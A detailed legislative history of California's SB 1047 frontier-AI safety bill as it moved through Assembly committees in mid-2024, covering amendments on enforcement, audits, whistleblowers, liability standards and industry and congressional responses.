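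The committee dropped the rule that a harm counted as a critical harm only if it would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model. Staff gave the example of a robot that went on a stabbing spree, which the old rule might have excused because the robot's maker could have picked up a knife. The replacement excluded only harms from information that was already publicly accessible. Staff called this imperfect because that information might have come from another advanced AI model. Cyberattacks and crimes that a model committed on its own had previously needed to cause $500 million in damage, but under the new text mass casualties were enough without that damage. However, a model's own conduct now had to amount to a serious or violent felony, whereas any breach of the Penal Code could count before.

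The version of the bill that came out of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection required a developer, from 1 January 2028, to get a certificate of compliance from a state-accredited outside auditor before using a covered model or making it available. The Future of Life Institute had asked for accredited auditors in April. Staff insisted that the bill created no "state-sponsored licensing regime", and Wiener told the hearing that he had rejected licenses, but a company would still have needed an auditor's approval to release a model. The auditor would have been a private firm, and it would have checked compliance with the bill rather than judged whether the model was safe.

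Because the Division would now decide which models the bill covered and who could audit them, the committee put a five-member Board of Frontier Models in charge of it. From 2026 the governor would appoint three members, one each from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia, subject to Senate confirmation. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would appoint one each. Staff hoped the mix would keep the Division fair. Two of the five seats were reserved for groups with a direct interest in looser rules, and there were none for safety researchers or consumer groups. The committee also moved the Division from the Department of Technology to that department's parent, the Government Operations Agency.

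Wiener agreed to look for a narrower exclusion for information that models produce, give the Board a fuller structure, and move CalCompute into the state's university system. He also agreed to rework enforcement and whistleblower protections with the Assembly Judiciary Committee, which heard the bill on 2 July.

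## The Assembly Judiciary Committee, July 2024

SB 1047 came before the Assembly Judiciary Committee on 2 July, the day before the deadline for policy committees. The committee's staff wrote that most of the bill was outside their jurisdiction. They concentrated on who could sue, what a court could order, how juries would judge a developer and how the bill would protect employees who reported problems. Scott Wiener accepted amendments on enforcement and whistleblower protection at the start of the hearing, as he had promised the privacy committee, and the amended text came out on 3 July.

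### The witnesses

According to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety testified first. He said technical research alone would not make AI safe, and that the bill would give companies strong reasons to prioritize safety. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice said people had threatened members of the group and questioned its legitimacy because of its work on the bill.

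Laura Bennett spoke against the bill for CalChamber. The second opponent was Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-founder of the data company Databricks. He predicted that within a year of the bill's passage everyone would be using open models from abroad, probably from China, because the law would discourage developers from building them in California. Three of the six best open models on Chatbot Arena, a ranking his laboratory had created, were already Chinese. The ranking was evidence of real competition from China, but it supported his prediction less well, because no existing model was large enough for the bill to cover.

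The list of opponents had grown from nineteen to about 170 in two weeks, and most of the new names were start-ups. IBM opposed the bill, Google opposed it unless amended, and Meta registered concerns. The Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce, which had supported the bill in the Senate, now opposed it.

Damon Connolly, a Democrat, asked the opponents whether voluntary promises were enough when the harms could be catastrophic, and whether they had signed any. Stoica did not say whether he had. He called the risks and the tests hypothetical. He wanted the state to fund an institute that would publish benchmarks, and said public and commercial pressure would lead companies to use them. He said nobody had regulated cars in 1900. Wiener replied that a massive number of people had died by the time regulation came in the 1960s. Hendrycks said that Meta had disbanded its responsible AI team and that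 safety staff were leaving OpenAI.

To illustrate the danger, the staff analysis cited the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and the Colonial Pipeline attack of 2021, which it wrongly described as uses of AI. WannaCry was a conventional worm that exploited a flaw in Windows, and the Colonial Pipeline attackers got in with a stolen password.

### When the state could sue

The bill's standard for lawsuits was "reasonable cause" when Thomas Umberg questioned it in April. Under the 20 June text, the Attorney General could sue after finding that someone was violating the law. The 3 July text, which LegiScan reproduces, required no finding and instead listed unlawful acts, covering breaches of the safety, cloud, pricing and whistleblower rules. Wiener had told Umberg that attorneys general can normally sue without meeting a particular threshold, which would make the July version the closest to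 normal practice.

The new text also let the Labor Commissioner, who enforces the state's employment laws, sue over the whistleblower rules. Wiener still told the committee that only the Attorney General could sue.

He also told Joe Patterson, a Republican, that a developer could be sued only if it had neglected its duties and a catastrophe had followed. He had made much the same claim in June, and it was wrong both times. From 2026, the bill would have let courts impose civil penalties even if no harm had occurred. At the 10% limit for a first violation, a company that released a harmless $100 million model without a safety protocol could have owed $10 million.

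Other remedies changed more, partly because the new section dropped most of the delays that Wiener had added on 30 April.

| Remedy | 20 June | 3 July |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty | For violations from January 2026; no harm needed | Same |
| Damages | For violations from July 2025 | No delay |
| Order to delete the model | For violations from January 2026; harm or imminent threat needed | No delay; harm or imminent threat needed |
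| Order to shut the model down | For violations from January 2026, or earlier if the threat was imminent; no harm needed | No delay; harm or imminent threat needed |

The bill would have let a court order a shutdown over harm far less severe than a critical harm, including any injury, theft or property damage, however small. The staff analysis did not mention the lost delays. Their loss may have been a side effect of replacing the whole section.

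The rewrite had other drafting problems. The old text let courts award damages to "persons aggrieved", but the new text entitled the state to recover damages without specifying who would receive them. Read literally, the new text also let the Labor Commissioner claim the 10% penalty, so retaliation against a single employee could have cost a company $10 million.

Patterson thought developers should test their models but worried that the penalties were too heavy for such a new practice and might drive away investment. He suggested starting with testing and reporting. Wiener answered that the Attorney General had enough staff to pursue only the most extreme cases, as with housing law, where the office had filed very few lawsuits. That forecast was reasonable, but the bill would not have required a later Attorney General to be as selective.

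Patterson then asked why the state needed a new power if injured people could already sue. Wiener said his bill defined a duty to test so that fewer of those lawsuits would be necessary. But the bill might also have made them easier to win, because California courts can presume negligence when a defendant has broken a safety law and caused the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent.

### What "reasonable assurance" demanded

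Bennett said the bill required developers to guarantee they could prevent certain harms. Wiener called that "simply untrue", and the bill's text supports him. The developer's safety protocol had to give reasonable assurance against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Even after a catastrophe, the state would have had to show that the protocol was inadequate, that the company had not followed it, or that the company had broken another of the bill's rules.

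Bennett also said developers would have to certify under penalty of perjury that a model would not lead to certain outcomes. In the yearly certificate, a company actually had to state that it had complied with the bill. Wiener compared the perjury rule to the one for driver's license applications, which punishes deliberate lies but not mistakes, and asked opponents to stop saying the bill would send developers to prison.

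The wording of the reasonable assurance standard did not change on 3 July. The bill said only that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty, so a court would have had to decide how much less was enough. The industry coalition's complaint about vagueness was therefore fair, although in its letter the coalition still attacked a "hazardous capability" rule that the privacy committee had removed two weeks earlier. Reasonable care replaced the standard in August.

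The closest thing to an explanation was in the model jury instructions that the Frontier Model Division would draft for the Judicial Council. Staff thought the five factors in the June text might be too technical, and the July text cut them to four. Jurors would still have compared a developer's protocol with those of similar companies and considered how rigorously the developer had investigated its model's risks. The July text dropped the question of whether following the protocol might have prevented the harm, which could have helped a developer whose lapse had made no difference to the outcome.

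The ban on using dangerous models also had a gap. Lawyers at Foley (2024) pointed out that the ban covered only commercial or public use, so its effect on companies that used a model in-house was unclear. The developer still had to assess the model and put safeguards in place before using it at all.

### What other people did with a model

Bennett compared the bill to making engine designers certify that nobody could misuse their engine to build a dangerous car. Wiener answered that the law holds a pilot responsible for crashing a plane into a building and also requires the manufacturer to design planes safely. His reply was partly fair, because manufacturers already have to design for misuse they can foresee. But the bill mostly concerned deliberate crimes by strangers, and courts are more reluctant to hold manufacturers liable for those.

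The committee's chair, Ash Kalra, asked about developers who release their models openly. Wiener said these developers could already be sued when someone used their model to do harm, and pointed to the June changes on shutdown and fine-tuning. Those changes still left developers responsible for safeguards on copies that others had modified below the fine-tuning threshold.

The 3 July text changed which harms counted:

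- **Other software.** Harm from a model combined with other software no longer counted unless the model had materially contributed to the software's ability to cause it.
- **Public information.** Harm from information available elsewhere remained excluded, but only if the information was available from a source other than a covered model. This dealt with the privacy committee's worry that one advanced AI might excuse another.
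- **Cyberattacks.** The model now had to provide "precise instructions" for an attack on critical infrastructure. It was unclear whether writing the attack code for someone would have qualified.
- **A model's own conduct.** The June text required a serious or violent felony. The July text covered any crime in the Penal Code that required intent, recklessness or gross negligence, if it led to death, serious injury, or damage to or loss of property.

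The first and third changes helped developers, while the last widened their exposure. The minimum of mass casualties or $500 million in damage still applied to both cyberattacks and a model's own conduct.

A new clause also voided any contract term that shifted liability under the bill to someone else in exchange for access to a developer's products. A developer could not have used its terms of service to make customers pay for its own violations.

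### Whistleblowers

In June, the privacy committee's staff had quoted an open letter from AI company employees. The employees called ordinary whistleblower law insufficient because it protects reports of illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They also said that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking out. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee and also sat on the Judiciary Committee, told The Markup (*Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, 2024) that she had helped add whistleblower protections to the bill because insiders felt muzzled by such agreements.

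The June text mostly repeated existing law. It protected employees who told the Attorney General that a developer was breaking the bill's safety rules. The July text also protected those who reported an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even when the company had broken no law and even if the model was too small for the bill to cover. It barred companies from using employment terms to stop such reports, applied the same rules to contractors and subcontractors, and also let employees go to the Labor Commissioner.

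The bill already required developers to offer an anonymous internal channel and give employees monthly updates on their complaints. It now also required developers to keep the records for seven years and either post notices of employees' rights or send them every six months.

The protection applied only at companies that had developed a covered model and at their contractors, so it did not cover people at firms with only smaller models. It covered reports to the two state offices but not to journalists.

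The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which would support the bill if amended, had asked for strong whistleblower protections and a right for individuals to sue. Oakland Privacy and the American Economic Liberties Project also wanted that right. The July text gave employees more protection but did not include a right for the public to sue.

### Audits and the June promises

The July text removed the June requirement for an accredited auditor's certificate before release, along with the accreditation scheme. From 2028, developers would instead hire an outside auditor every year to report on compliance, list any violations and assess the company's internal controls. Staff called this "more robust auditing", and the required contents of the report were clearer. But an auditor could no longer have held up a release, and the state's role in auditing would have been limited to issuing guidance.

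CalMatters reproduces the list of promises in the privacy committee's June analysis. The main ones fared as follows.

| June promise | In the 3 July text |
|---|---|
| Restructure enforcement | Done, with a new section |
| Expand whistleblower protections | Done |
| Move CalCompute into the state's university system | Put off; still under the Department of Technology |
| Give the Board of Frontier Models a fuller structure | Put off; same five seats |
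| Narrow the exclusion for information from a model | Partly done |

Wiener kept in full only the two promises he had made about subjects within the committee's jurisdiction. CalCompute and the Board were outside it, so the delay on them is not evidence that he had changed his mind.

### The Y Combinator letter

Y Combinator, the start-up investor, had organised a letter to Kalra and Bauer-Kahan on behalf of dozens of AI companies. The analyses on CalMatters and *California Bill to Regulate Artificial Intelligence Heats up AI Debate* (Gillmore, 2024) give its four objections.

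It wanted liability to fall on people who misuse AI instead of on developers, but the bill was not changed in response. It also objected to a fixed computing threshold because it might not capture the abilities or risks of future models. The privacy committee had partly addressed this objection in June by letting the Division reset the threshold starting in 2027, though the $100 million condition stayed in the law.

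The letter also warned that a mandatory kill switch could amount to a ban on open-source AI. The June text had already limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled.

Finally, the companies feared that the term "frontier model" was vague enough to cover Google's search algorithm or any social media service. They were mistaken, because the duties applied to a "covered model", which the bill defined by computing power and cost. Their general complaint about vague language was stronger, since the bill still did not positively define "reasonable assurance".

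### Kalra's position and the vote

Kalra, who represented San Jose, said neither he nor Wiener wanted to stifle innovation in the region between their two cities. He praised a six-page letter in which Wiener had answered critics, said the bill struck "the appropriate balance", and seconded the motion to pass it.

Before the vote, Patterson said Governor Newsom seemed to favour a hands-off approach and asked whether he would support the bill. "I speak for Scott Wiener, not Gavin Newsom," Wiener replied, adding that he would eagerly welcome the governor's feedback.

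The committee sent the bill to Appropriations by 9 votes to 1, with two members not voting, according to LegiScan. Neither that tally nor the hearing transcript identifies who voted no. The committee's *Agenda* (2024) lists twelve members, of whom nine were Democrats and three were Republicans (Patterson, Diane Dixon and Kate Sanchez). Since the yes votes match the number of Democrats, the no vote probably came from a Republican. Near the end of the hearing, Kalra said that everyone except Sanchez had caught up on votes, which makes Dixon or Patterson somewhat more likely.

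## The Assembly Appropriations Committee and the August 2024 amendments

When the Legislature began its July recess, SB 1047 had one committee left to pass, Assembly Appropriations, chaired by Buffy Wicks, an Oakland Democrat. The committee placed the bill on its suspense file on 7 August and released it on 15 August by 11 votes to 3. The amended text, published on 19 August, dropped the Frontier Model Division, the penalty of perjury and the reasonable assurance standard. It also barred the state from fining a developer for a violation that had harmed nobody and put nobody at imminent risk.

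### The suspense file, 7 to 15 August

The committee had 295 bills to consider on 7 August. Wicks read out the rules, which appear in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2024). When a senator waived the presentation of a bill bound for the suspense file, members of the public could give only their name, organisation and position on it, and all such comments had to fit into 40 minutes. Lobbyists spoke about tribal casinos, Holocaust education and juvenile justice, but nobody in the comment period mentioned SB 1047. A lobbyist for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had asked for changes to the bill, spoke on other bills.

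The committee's staff had published their fiscal analysis two days earlier. Cost alone was enough to send the bill to the suspense file. The Department of Technology's spring estimate was more than $9 million a year, about 60 times the $150,000 threshold in the committee's rules for the next session. The Assembly had since added a board, annual regulations and a role for the Labor Commissioner, none of which reduced the bill's cost.

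On 15 August Wicks announced the results for 315 bills and said a "pretty constrained budget environment" influenced the decisions. The official list, the California Assembly's *Assembly Committee on Appropriations Suspense File* (2024), includes twelve bills by Scott Wiener, three of which the committee held. The committee also held another senator's bill for a state AI research hub. CalCompute was a similar project, but its funding depended on a later budget.

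According to CalMatters' transcript of the 15 August hearing, Wicks said in one sentence that SB 1047 would pass with author's amendments "to change reporting and auditing requirements" and to narrow the CalCompute provisions, "out on a B roll call". The last phrase appears to mean a party-line vote. Wicks had used it at the earlier hearing while naming the Republicans who were departing from the pattern, so the three votes against SB 1047 probably came from Republicans.

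The committee heard no testimony and held no debate. Wicks said the wording of the amendments would be online the following Monday, four days after the vote. Her summary left out the elimination of the Division, the new standard of care and the limit on penalties. To learn about those changes, people had to rely on Wiener's press release or on Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. That evening, SiliconANGLE's *California advances AI regulation bill amid Silicon Valley concerns* (2024) still reported that developers would have to give "reasonable assurance" against a catastrophe.

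### Why a spending committee rewrote the bill

Some of the amendments would have saved the state money. Abolishing the Division and shrinking CalCompute removed much of the work for which the Department of Technology had wanted 26 positions. But the change from reasonable assurance to reasonable care and the new fine-tuning threshold offered no obvious savings.

Much of this was due to the legislative calendar. Most of the bill's opponents had registered only in the two weeks before the policy committees' deadline of 3 July. After that, the bill could be changed only in the Appropriations Committee, until 16 August, or on the Assembly floor, until 23 August. Floor amendments require a public vote of the house, but in Appropriations an author could settle the changes in private and the chair could announce them in a sentence.

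The suspense file also put pressure on Wiener, because the chair could end the bill for the year without giving a reason. Beyond the committee, he needed 41 votes on the Assembly floor and then the signature of a governor who had said little about the bill. Wicks called the changes author's amendments, which means Wiener at least accepted them. The record does not show which he volunteered and which others required.

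On 2 August Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken the country's lead in AI. Ten days earlier, Anthropic had sent a letter with a detailed list of the changes it wanted, and had offered its support in return.

### What Anthropic asked for in July

Anthropic (2024) addressed its letter of 23 July to Wicks and sent Wiener a copy. The company did not support the bill as it stood, but committed to doing so if the Legislature made all the changes on the company's list. If the committee agreed to only some of them, Anthropic "may or may not" support the result.

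Anthropic accepted the bill's premise. It thought AI systems would probably become capable of catastrophic harm in the near future and that companies lacked adequate incentives to manage the risk. It had applied its Responsible Scaling Policy to two major product launches and found the work a reasonable burden for any company able to train a covered model.

Anthropic objected mainly to what it called pre-harm enforcement, in which the state could sue over an inadequate safety plan before any harm occurred. Its leaders, including its chief executive, had spent months drafting the company's own policy, and still found many ambiguities during the first launch under it. The company expected state officials with no experience of building frontier models to do worse, and feared that they would lock the industry into poor practices.

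It proposed deterrence instead. A developer could decide what went into its safety plan, but would have to publish the plan and be truthful about whether it followed the plan. If a defect in the plan materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if someone else had set the catastrophe off.

Anthropic knew that courts do not normally treat manufacturers this way. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, the laptop's maker is not liable, because it had no realistic way to prevent the misuse. Anthropic argued that AI developers differ because they can train a model to refuse to take part in destructive acts, and so have a duty to investigate such uses and take reasonable measures against them. The argument is weaker for open-weight models than for models that a company runs on its own servers, because people who download the weights can remove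 the trained refusals.

Deterrence also has a limit that the company did not discuss. It wrote that people who doubted catastrophic risk could decline to guard against it "at their own peril", but the public would share that peril. A company also cannot pay more in damages than it owns, so once a disaster is large enough, greater harm no longer increases the threat of liability.

The table compares Anthropic's requests with what the Legislature did in August. The outcomes follow Calvin's overview and the enrolled text.

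| Anthropic's request | Outcome | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Before any harm, act only against a company that has no plan, does not publish or follow it, lies about it, or creates an imminent catastrophic risk | Partly granted | Penalties needed harm or imminent risk, but the Attorney General could seek an injunction over any violation |
| Make the quality of the plan a factor in judging reasonable care | Granted | The text listed it among the relevant factors |
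| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Partly granted | The Division went, but another agency took over its guidance and could change the compute threshold, which Anthropic wanted it only to raise |
| Drop the uniform pricing rules | Granted | |
| Drop identity checks on cloud customers | Refused | |
| Protect only whistleblowers who report false statements or breaches of the plan | Refused | |
| Take contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Partly granted | Contractors stayed in, but could use the developer's internal reporting channel |
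| Ask for less exact descriptions of tests before training | Partly granted | Developers would record specific tests before release instead |
| Make clear that outsiders may test a model before anyone has shown it to be safe | Granted | The enrolled text exempted "reasonable evaluation" from the ban on using risky models |
| Remove perjury and other criminal penalties | Granted | |
| Exclude American military and intelligence operations from critical harm | Apparently refused | Calvin listed no such change |
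| Remove the clause on other harms of comparable severity | Refused | |
| Publish a redacted plan and keep a copy for five years, instead of filing it with the state | Partly granted | Developers would publish it, but also send it to the Attorney General, and keep it for five years after the model left the market |
| Count a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10% of the original's cost, whichever is greater | Partly granted | The text added the $10 million but not the 10% |
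| Replace deletion of a model's weights with storage of a few secure copies | Partly granted | The text stopped naming deletion as a remedy and did not add secure storage |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents | Refused | |

Four requests succeeded in full, seven succeeded in part, and five failed. Anthropic told Governor Newsom on 21 August that the new text was about "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill".

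Wiener gave developers more than Anthropic had requested on one point. Anthropic's proposal would have allowed the state to act against a company that never published a plan or lied about following it, even if no harm resulted. The August text allowed a civil penalty for those failures only if they caused harm or an imminent risk.

### The text before and after

The next table compares the 3 July version with the August one. It omits the smaller changes that the table of Anthropic's requests already covers.

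| Subject | 3 July | August |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalties on developers | For any violation from January 2026 | Only for a violation that caused harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety |
| Yearly compliance document | A certificate to the Division, under penalty of perjury | A statement to the Attorney General, with no penalty of perjury |
| Responsible state body | The Frontier Model Division, inside the Government Operations Agency | The Government Operations Agency itself |
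| Board of Frontier Models | Five members | Nine members |
| Developer's standard of conduct | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| Fine-tuner becomes responsible | At 3 × 10²⁵ operations | At the same figure, if the computing also cost at least $10 million |
| Safety protocols and audit reports | Sent to the Division | Published with redactions; the Attorney General could see the full text |
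| Rules for auditors | Guidance | Binding regulations, and penalties for knowingly false reports |
| Prices of models and computing | Public and uniform | No rule |
| CalCompute | Under the Department of Technology | Meant for the University of California |

**Penalties and injunctions.** Under the July text, a court could fine a developer even if no harm had occurred, but could order a model's deletion or shutdown only if there was harm or an imminent threat. The August text allowed fines only if there was harm or imminent risk. Injunctions followed ordinary California law, which lets a judge act on a wrong that threatens irreparable injury. The text also stopped naming shutdown and deletion as remedies, though Calvin's account does not suggest that a judge could not have ordered a shutdown in a severe case.

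In June and July, Wiener had told committees that the state could sue only after a catastrophe, though the bill contained no such limit. The August amendment brought the text closer to his description, but it still allowed penalties against developers for harm short of a catastrophe, and injunctions without any harm.

The amendments removed the perjury provision, which ended the argument that the bill could send developers to prison. Calvin noted that existing law on filing false documents with a public agency still applied, so a company that lied in its statement of compliance would still have broken the law.

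Eliminating the Division changed less than it seemed to, because the Division had been part of the Government Operations Agency since June and had answered to the Board of Frontier Models. The agency kept the three jobs that Calvin considered most important: updating the compute thresholds, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. According to the enrolled bill's digest, as reproduced by BillSponsor, the Board would have had to approve the agency's regulations before they took effect.

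The four new seats on the Board added expertise in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and AI safety. The June version had reserved no seat for safety specialists. Developers' statements and incident reports would now go to the Attorney General, whose office has lawyers rather than AI researchers. Senator Dave Min had asked in April whether the state had enough expertise to supervise AI, and this amendment gave more reason to doubt that it did.

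Calvin presented the $10 million floor for fine-tuning as permanent protection for open-source developers, because no agency could lower it. At the mid-2024 prices in the earlier worked example, 3 × 10²⁵ operations cost about $52 million, so the floor would have excluded nobody at first. If the cost of computing halved every two years, the floor would have started to matter in about 2029. Its more immediate effect was to limit the agency, which could have lowered the operations threshold from 2027 but could not have covered anyone who spent less than $10 million. At 2024 prices, that amount buys about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

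Anthropic's formula would have protected fine-tuners more, because a covered model cost more than $100 million and 10% of its cost was therefore always more than $10 million. For a model that cost $174 million, the threshold would have been $17.4 million.

A second clause dealt with open models that several people had already fine-tuned. Someone who downloads such a model may not know how much fine-tuning others have done, so only a person whose own fine-tuning reached the whole threshold would take on a developer's duties.

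Under another clause, a developer was responsible only for harm that its own model had caused or materially enabled. Calvin gave the example of a criminal who turned a safe model into a dangerous one but could just as easily have built the dangerous model from scratch. The original developer would not be liable in that case. This gave some reassurance to companies that release open weights, but it is more likely that the criminal could not have built the model from scratch, and then the developer still had to show that it had taken care.

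The enrolled version required yearly outside audits starting in January 2026, two years earlier than in the July text. The agency had until January 2027 to issue its regulations, so the first audits might have taken place before auditors had any binding rules.

Moving CalCompute to the University of California fulfilled a promise from June. The enrolled digest was less definite than Calvin's summary. It described a consortium within the Government Operations Agency that would write a framework for the cluster and send it to the Legislature by January 2026, once a budget had funded the work. The state would therefore have received a plan and would have had to decide later whether to build the cluster.

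### Reasonable assurance and reasonable care

"Reasonable assurance" is an auditing term for a high level of justified confidence, short of certainty, that a company's books contain no serious misstatement. In SB 1047, it meant the same level of confidence that a developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Negligence law ordinarily judges conduct by reasonable care, meaning the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. A careful driver can therefore hit a pedestrian without having been negligent.

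A developer might run every test the leading laboratories use and still get unclear results, because methods for drawing out a model's hidden abilities are still immature. Under reasonable assurance, it would have to add safeguards until it could be confident about the result, or hold the model back, even if nobody could have tested the model better. Under reasonable care, a court would ask whether a careful developer in that position would have gone ahead, so the public may have to bear the remaining uncertainty.

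American courts often decide what care requires by weighing the burden of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. In 1947, Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in which a person is negligent if the burden of the precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, times the size of the loss, *L*. Suppose another round of testing costs $1 million and would cut the chance of a disaster from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000.

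- If the disaster would cause $500 million in damage, the bill's minimum, the testing is worth 0.0001 × $500 million, or $50,000. A reasonable developer could skip it.
- If the disaster would kill 10,000 people, and a court valued each life at $10 million, the loss is $100 billion and the testing is worth $10 million. Skipping it would be negligent.

Juries rarely do this arithmetic, and nobody knows the true probabilities, but the example shows that reasonable care can be a demanding standard when the possible harm is very large. It also shows how the two standards differ, because under reasonable care a developer can stop testing when another test is no longer worth its cost, even if the developer has not become confident.

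The two standards differed less in the bill than in theory. Both versions referred to avoiding an "unreasonable" risk, which already involves weighing costs and benefits, and the July text did not require certainty. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* describes how opponents nevertheless kept saying that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no use of their models could cause a catastrophe. It also describes how Caltech researchers who opposed the bill called such confidence "virtually impossible". The article concludes that this misrepresentation probably helped to remove the standard. Calvin's explanation for the change was that models behave unexpectedly and developers cannot foresee every harm.

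The new term, reasonable care, had a practical advantage because California courts had applied it in many cases, while they had never applied reasonable assurance to an AI developer. The change answered much of the industry's complaint about vagueness. The bill also listed factors for a court to consider, including the quality of the developer's safety protocol and its investigation of risks.

The reasonable care standard can be weak in a young industry, because courts look at what similar companies do, and those companies may all be doing too little. But courts can require more than what is customary. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand's court held the owners of two tugboats liable for storm losses because the boats had no working radios, though few tugboat companies supplied them then.

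The bill added to the existing duty to take reasonable care. It settled that developers owe this duty even when a stranger commits the crime, which courts might otherwise have doubted. It also let the Attorney General enforce the duty and required developers to write down and publish how they would meet it. In his *Guide to SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who had followed the bill through its amendments, describes reasonable care as the default standard in common law and stresses that nobody would have to prove a model safe.

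### The members of Congress

Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on the day the bill went onto the suspense file. Her letter, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), asked the Legislature to set the bill aside for further study. Wiener and the Assembly refused, but the August amendments addressed some of her specific objections.

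Lofgren's first objection was that the science of testing was too immature and that the bill made companies follow guidance nobody had written yet. This was partly out of date, because since June the bill had only required developers to consider the guidance. The August amendments addressed her objection a little further, since reasonable care does not require tests that do not exist and developers no longer had to specify their tests before training.

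Lofgren also feared that developers would stop releasing open models if they were liable for misuse. The causation clause and the $10 million floor partly addressed this concern, but an original developer still had to guard against what people did with copies modified below the fine-tuning threshold. She cited a July federal report that had advised monitoring open models rather than restricting them for the time being.

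On "kill switches", she argued that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could turn off. The June text had already limited the shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled. The August text kept the requirement, so her objection still applied to start-ups that rent access to a model on a company's servers. But a company that rents out access can already cut off its customers, so the bill added little to that risk beyond the possibility of a court order.

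Her objection that the bill ignored misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes did not change it. Wiener had designed the bill to address catastrophic harm, and other bills that session covered some of the subjects she raised. A reply dated 11 August, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), disputed several of her claims and described innovation and public safety as complementary.

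On 15 August Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House, including Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna and Scott Peters, wrote to Newsom. GovTech's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* reported that they asked him to veto the bill, a request members of Congress rarely make about state legislation. The committee approved its amendments the same day, so the letter came too late to influence them.

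Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) responded to the amendments four days later in a letter to the Speaker of the Assembly, Robert Rivas. They wrote that Wiener had made "great improvements", and singled out the public reporting rules as good for transparency. They still opposed the bill, for four main reasons:

- Washington could better prevent chemical and biological attacks by controlling the physical materials and equipment.
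- California could not stop someone from releasing a dangerous open model in another state.
- Limiting the duties to a few large firms could help those firms to influence the regulators.
- There was too little evidence for so restrictive a law.

The Legislature did not address these arguments further in the Appropriations amendments, and could hardly have done so without abandoning the bill. The first argument is weaker than it appears, because a government can control laboratory materials and also require AI companies to test their models. The second repeated Roger Niello's point from April, which remains a real limit on what a state can do.

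### Was the bill gutted?

Zeff (2024) reported in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* that the amended bill gave the state less power over AI companies, and attributed the changes to Anthropic's advice. Others called the bill gutted. Wiener told Zeff that he had accepted "very reasonable amendments" and addressed the industry's core concerns. He maintained in a press release that removing the Division would not significantly affect the state's ability to hold bad actors accountable. Which of these accounts is right depends on the provision.

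The amendments weakened enforcement most in cases where no harm had yet occurred. Under the July text, a company that released a $100 million model without a safety protocol would have risked a $10 million penalty even if the model caused no harm. Under the August text, it would have owed nothing, and the Attorney General could at most have asked a judge to order it to comply. If the company thought that one such lapse in a hundred would lead to harm, its expected penalty fell from $10 million to $100,000, even if the state caught every lapse. The company would still have faced damages and private lawsuits after a disaster, but it would have had much less reason to follow the rules in an ordinary year.

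The amendments removed the pricing rules and reduced CalCompute to a planning exercise. These were the parts closest to the aims of Economic Security California Action, the sponsor that worried about the power of a few large companies, and "gutted" is a fair word for what happened to them.

Replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" weakened the developer's main duty somewhat, though less than opponents' descriptions of the old standard implied. Removing the perjury penalty and the Frontier Model Division mattered less, because the state was never likely to prosecute many executives and the Government Operations Agency kept the Division's main work. The new $10 million minimum for fine-tuning would have had no effect for years.

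Several changes made the bill stricter. Under the July version, only state officials would have received a developer's safety protocol. The amended bill let journalists, researchers and competitors read a redacted copy and compare it with what the company did. Auditors faced binding rules and fines for lying. The enrolled text also extended the ban on models that posed an unreasonable risk, so that it covered almost any use except training and evaluation. This closed a gap that lawyers at Foley had noticed for models used in-house. The exception for public information narrowed to what an ordinary person could reasonably find, so it would not have covered a model that assembled a weapon recipe from obscure virology papers.

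The amendments left the bill's basic duties almost intact. Before training a covered model, a developer still had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. It also had to test the model before release, hold it back if it posed an unreasonable risk, report incidents within 72 hours and not retaliate against whistleblowers. Cloud companies still had to check their customers. If these duties were the core of the bill, Wiener was right that it had survived. But the bill's sponsors had argued for months that voluntary promises were not enough, and the amended duties, which carried no fine until something went wrong, were closer to promises than those in the July version.

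The bill's strongest opponents continued to oppose it after the amendments. OpenAI came out against it within a week of the committee's vote. On 27 August a coalition writing to Newsom, in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), acknowledged that supporters had adopted amendments in good faith but still asked for a veto because the bill regulated the development of models. No change to penalties or standards could have met that objection.

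## The last two weeks and the final votes, 19 August to 9 September 2024

When the Appropriations Committee's amendments appeared in print on 19 August, the Legislature had twelve days left to finish its work for the year. SB 1047 still needed 41 votes in the Assembly, then 21 in the Senate to approve all the Assembly's changes since June. The bill won both votes comfortably but met much more opposition than it had in May.

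### The floor amendments of 22 August

The Assembly amended the bill once more on 22 August, a day before the deadline for floor amendments. The official history, which BillSponsor reproduces, lists this as "Read third time and amended" without describing the changes.

Later accounts suggest that the floor amendments were minor. On 29 August Wiener told the Senate that the Assembly had changed the civil penalties, removed some criminal ones, simplified injunctions and replaced the proposed new agency with an existing one. He also mentioned "other amendments", which he did not specify. The Appropriations Committee had approved all four named changes on 15 August. When Brice described the most recent amendments on 26 August, he likewise named only the removal of the new regulator and of the criminal penalty for lying to the state. If the floor amendments had included a significant concession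 to industry, Wiener would have had good reason to mention it.

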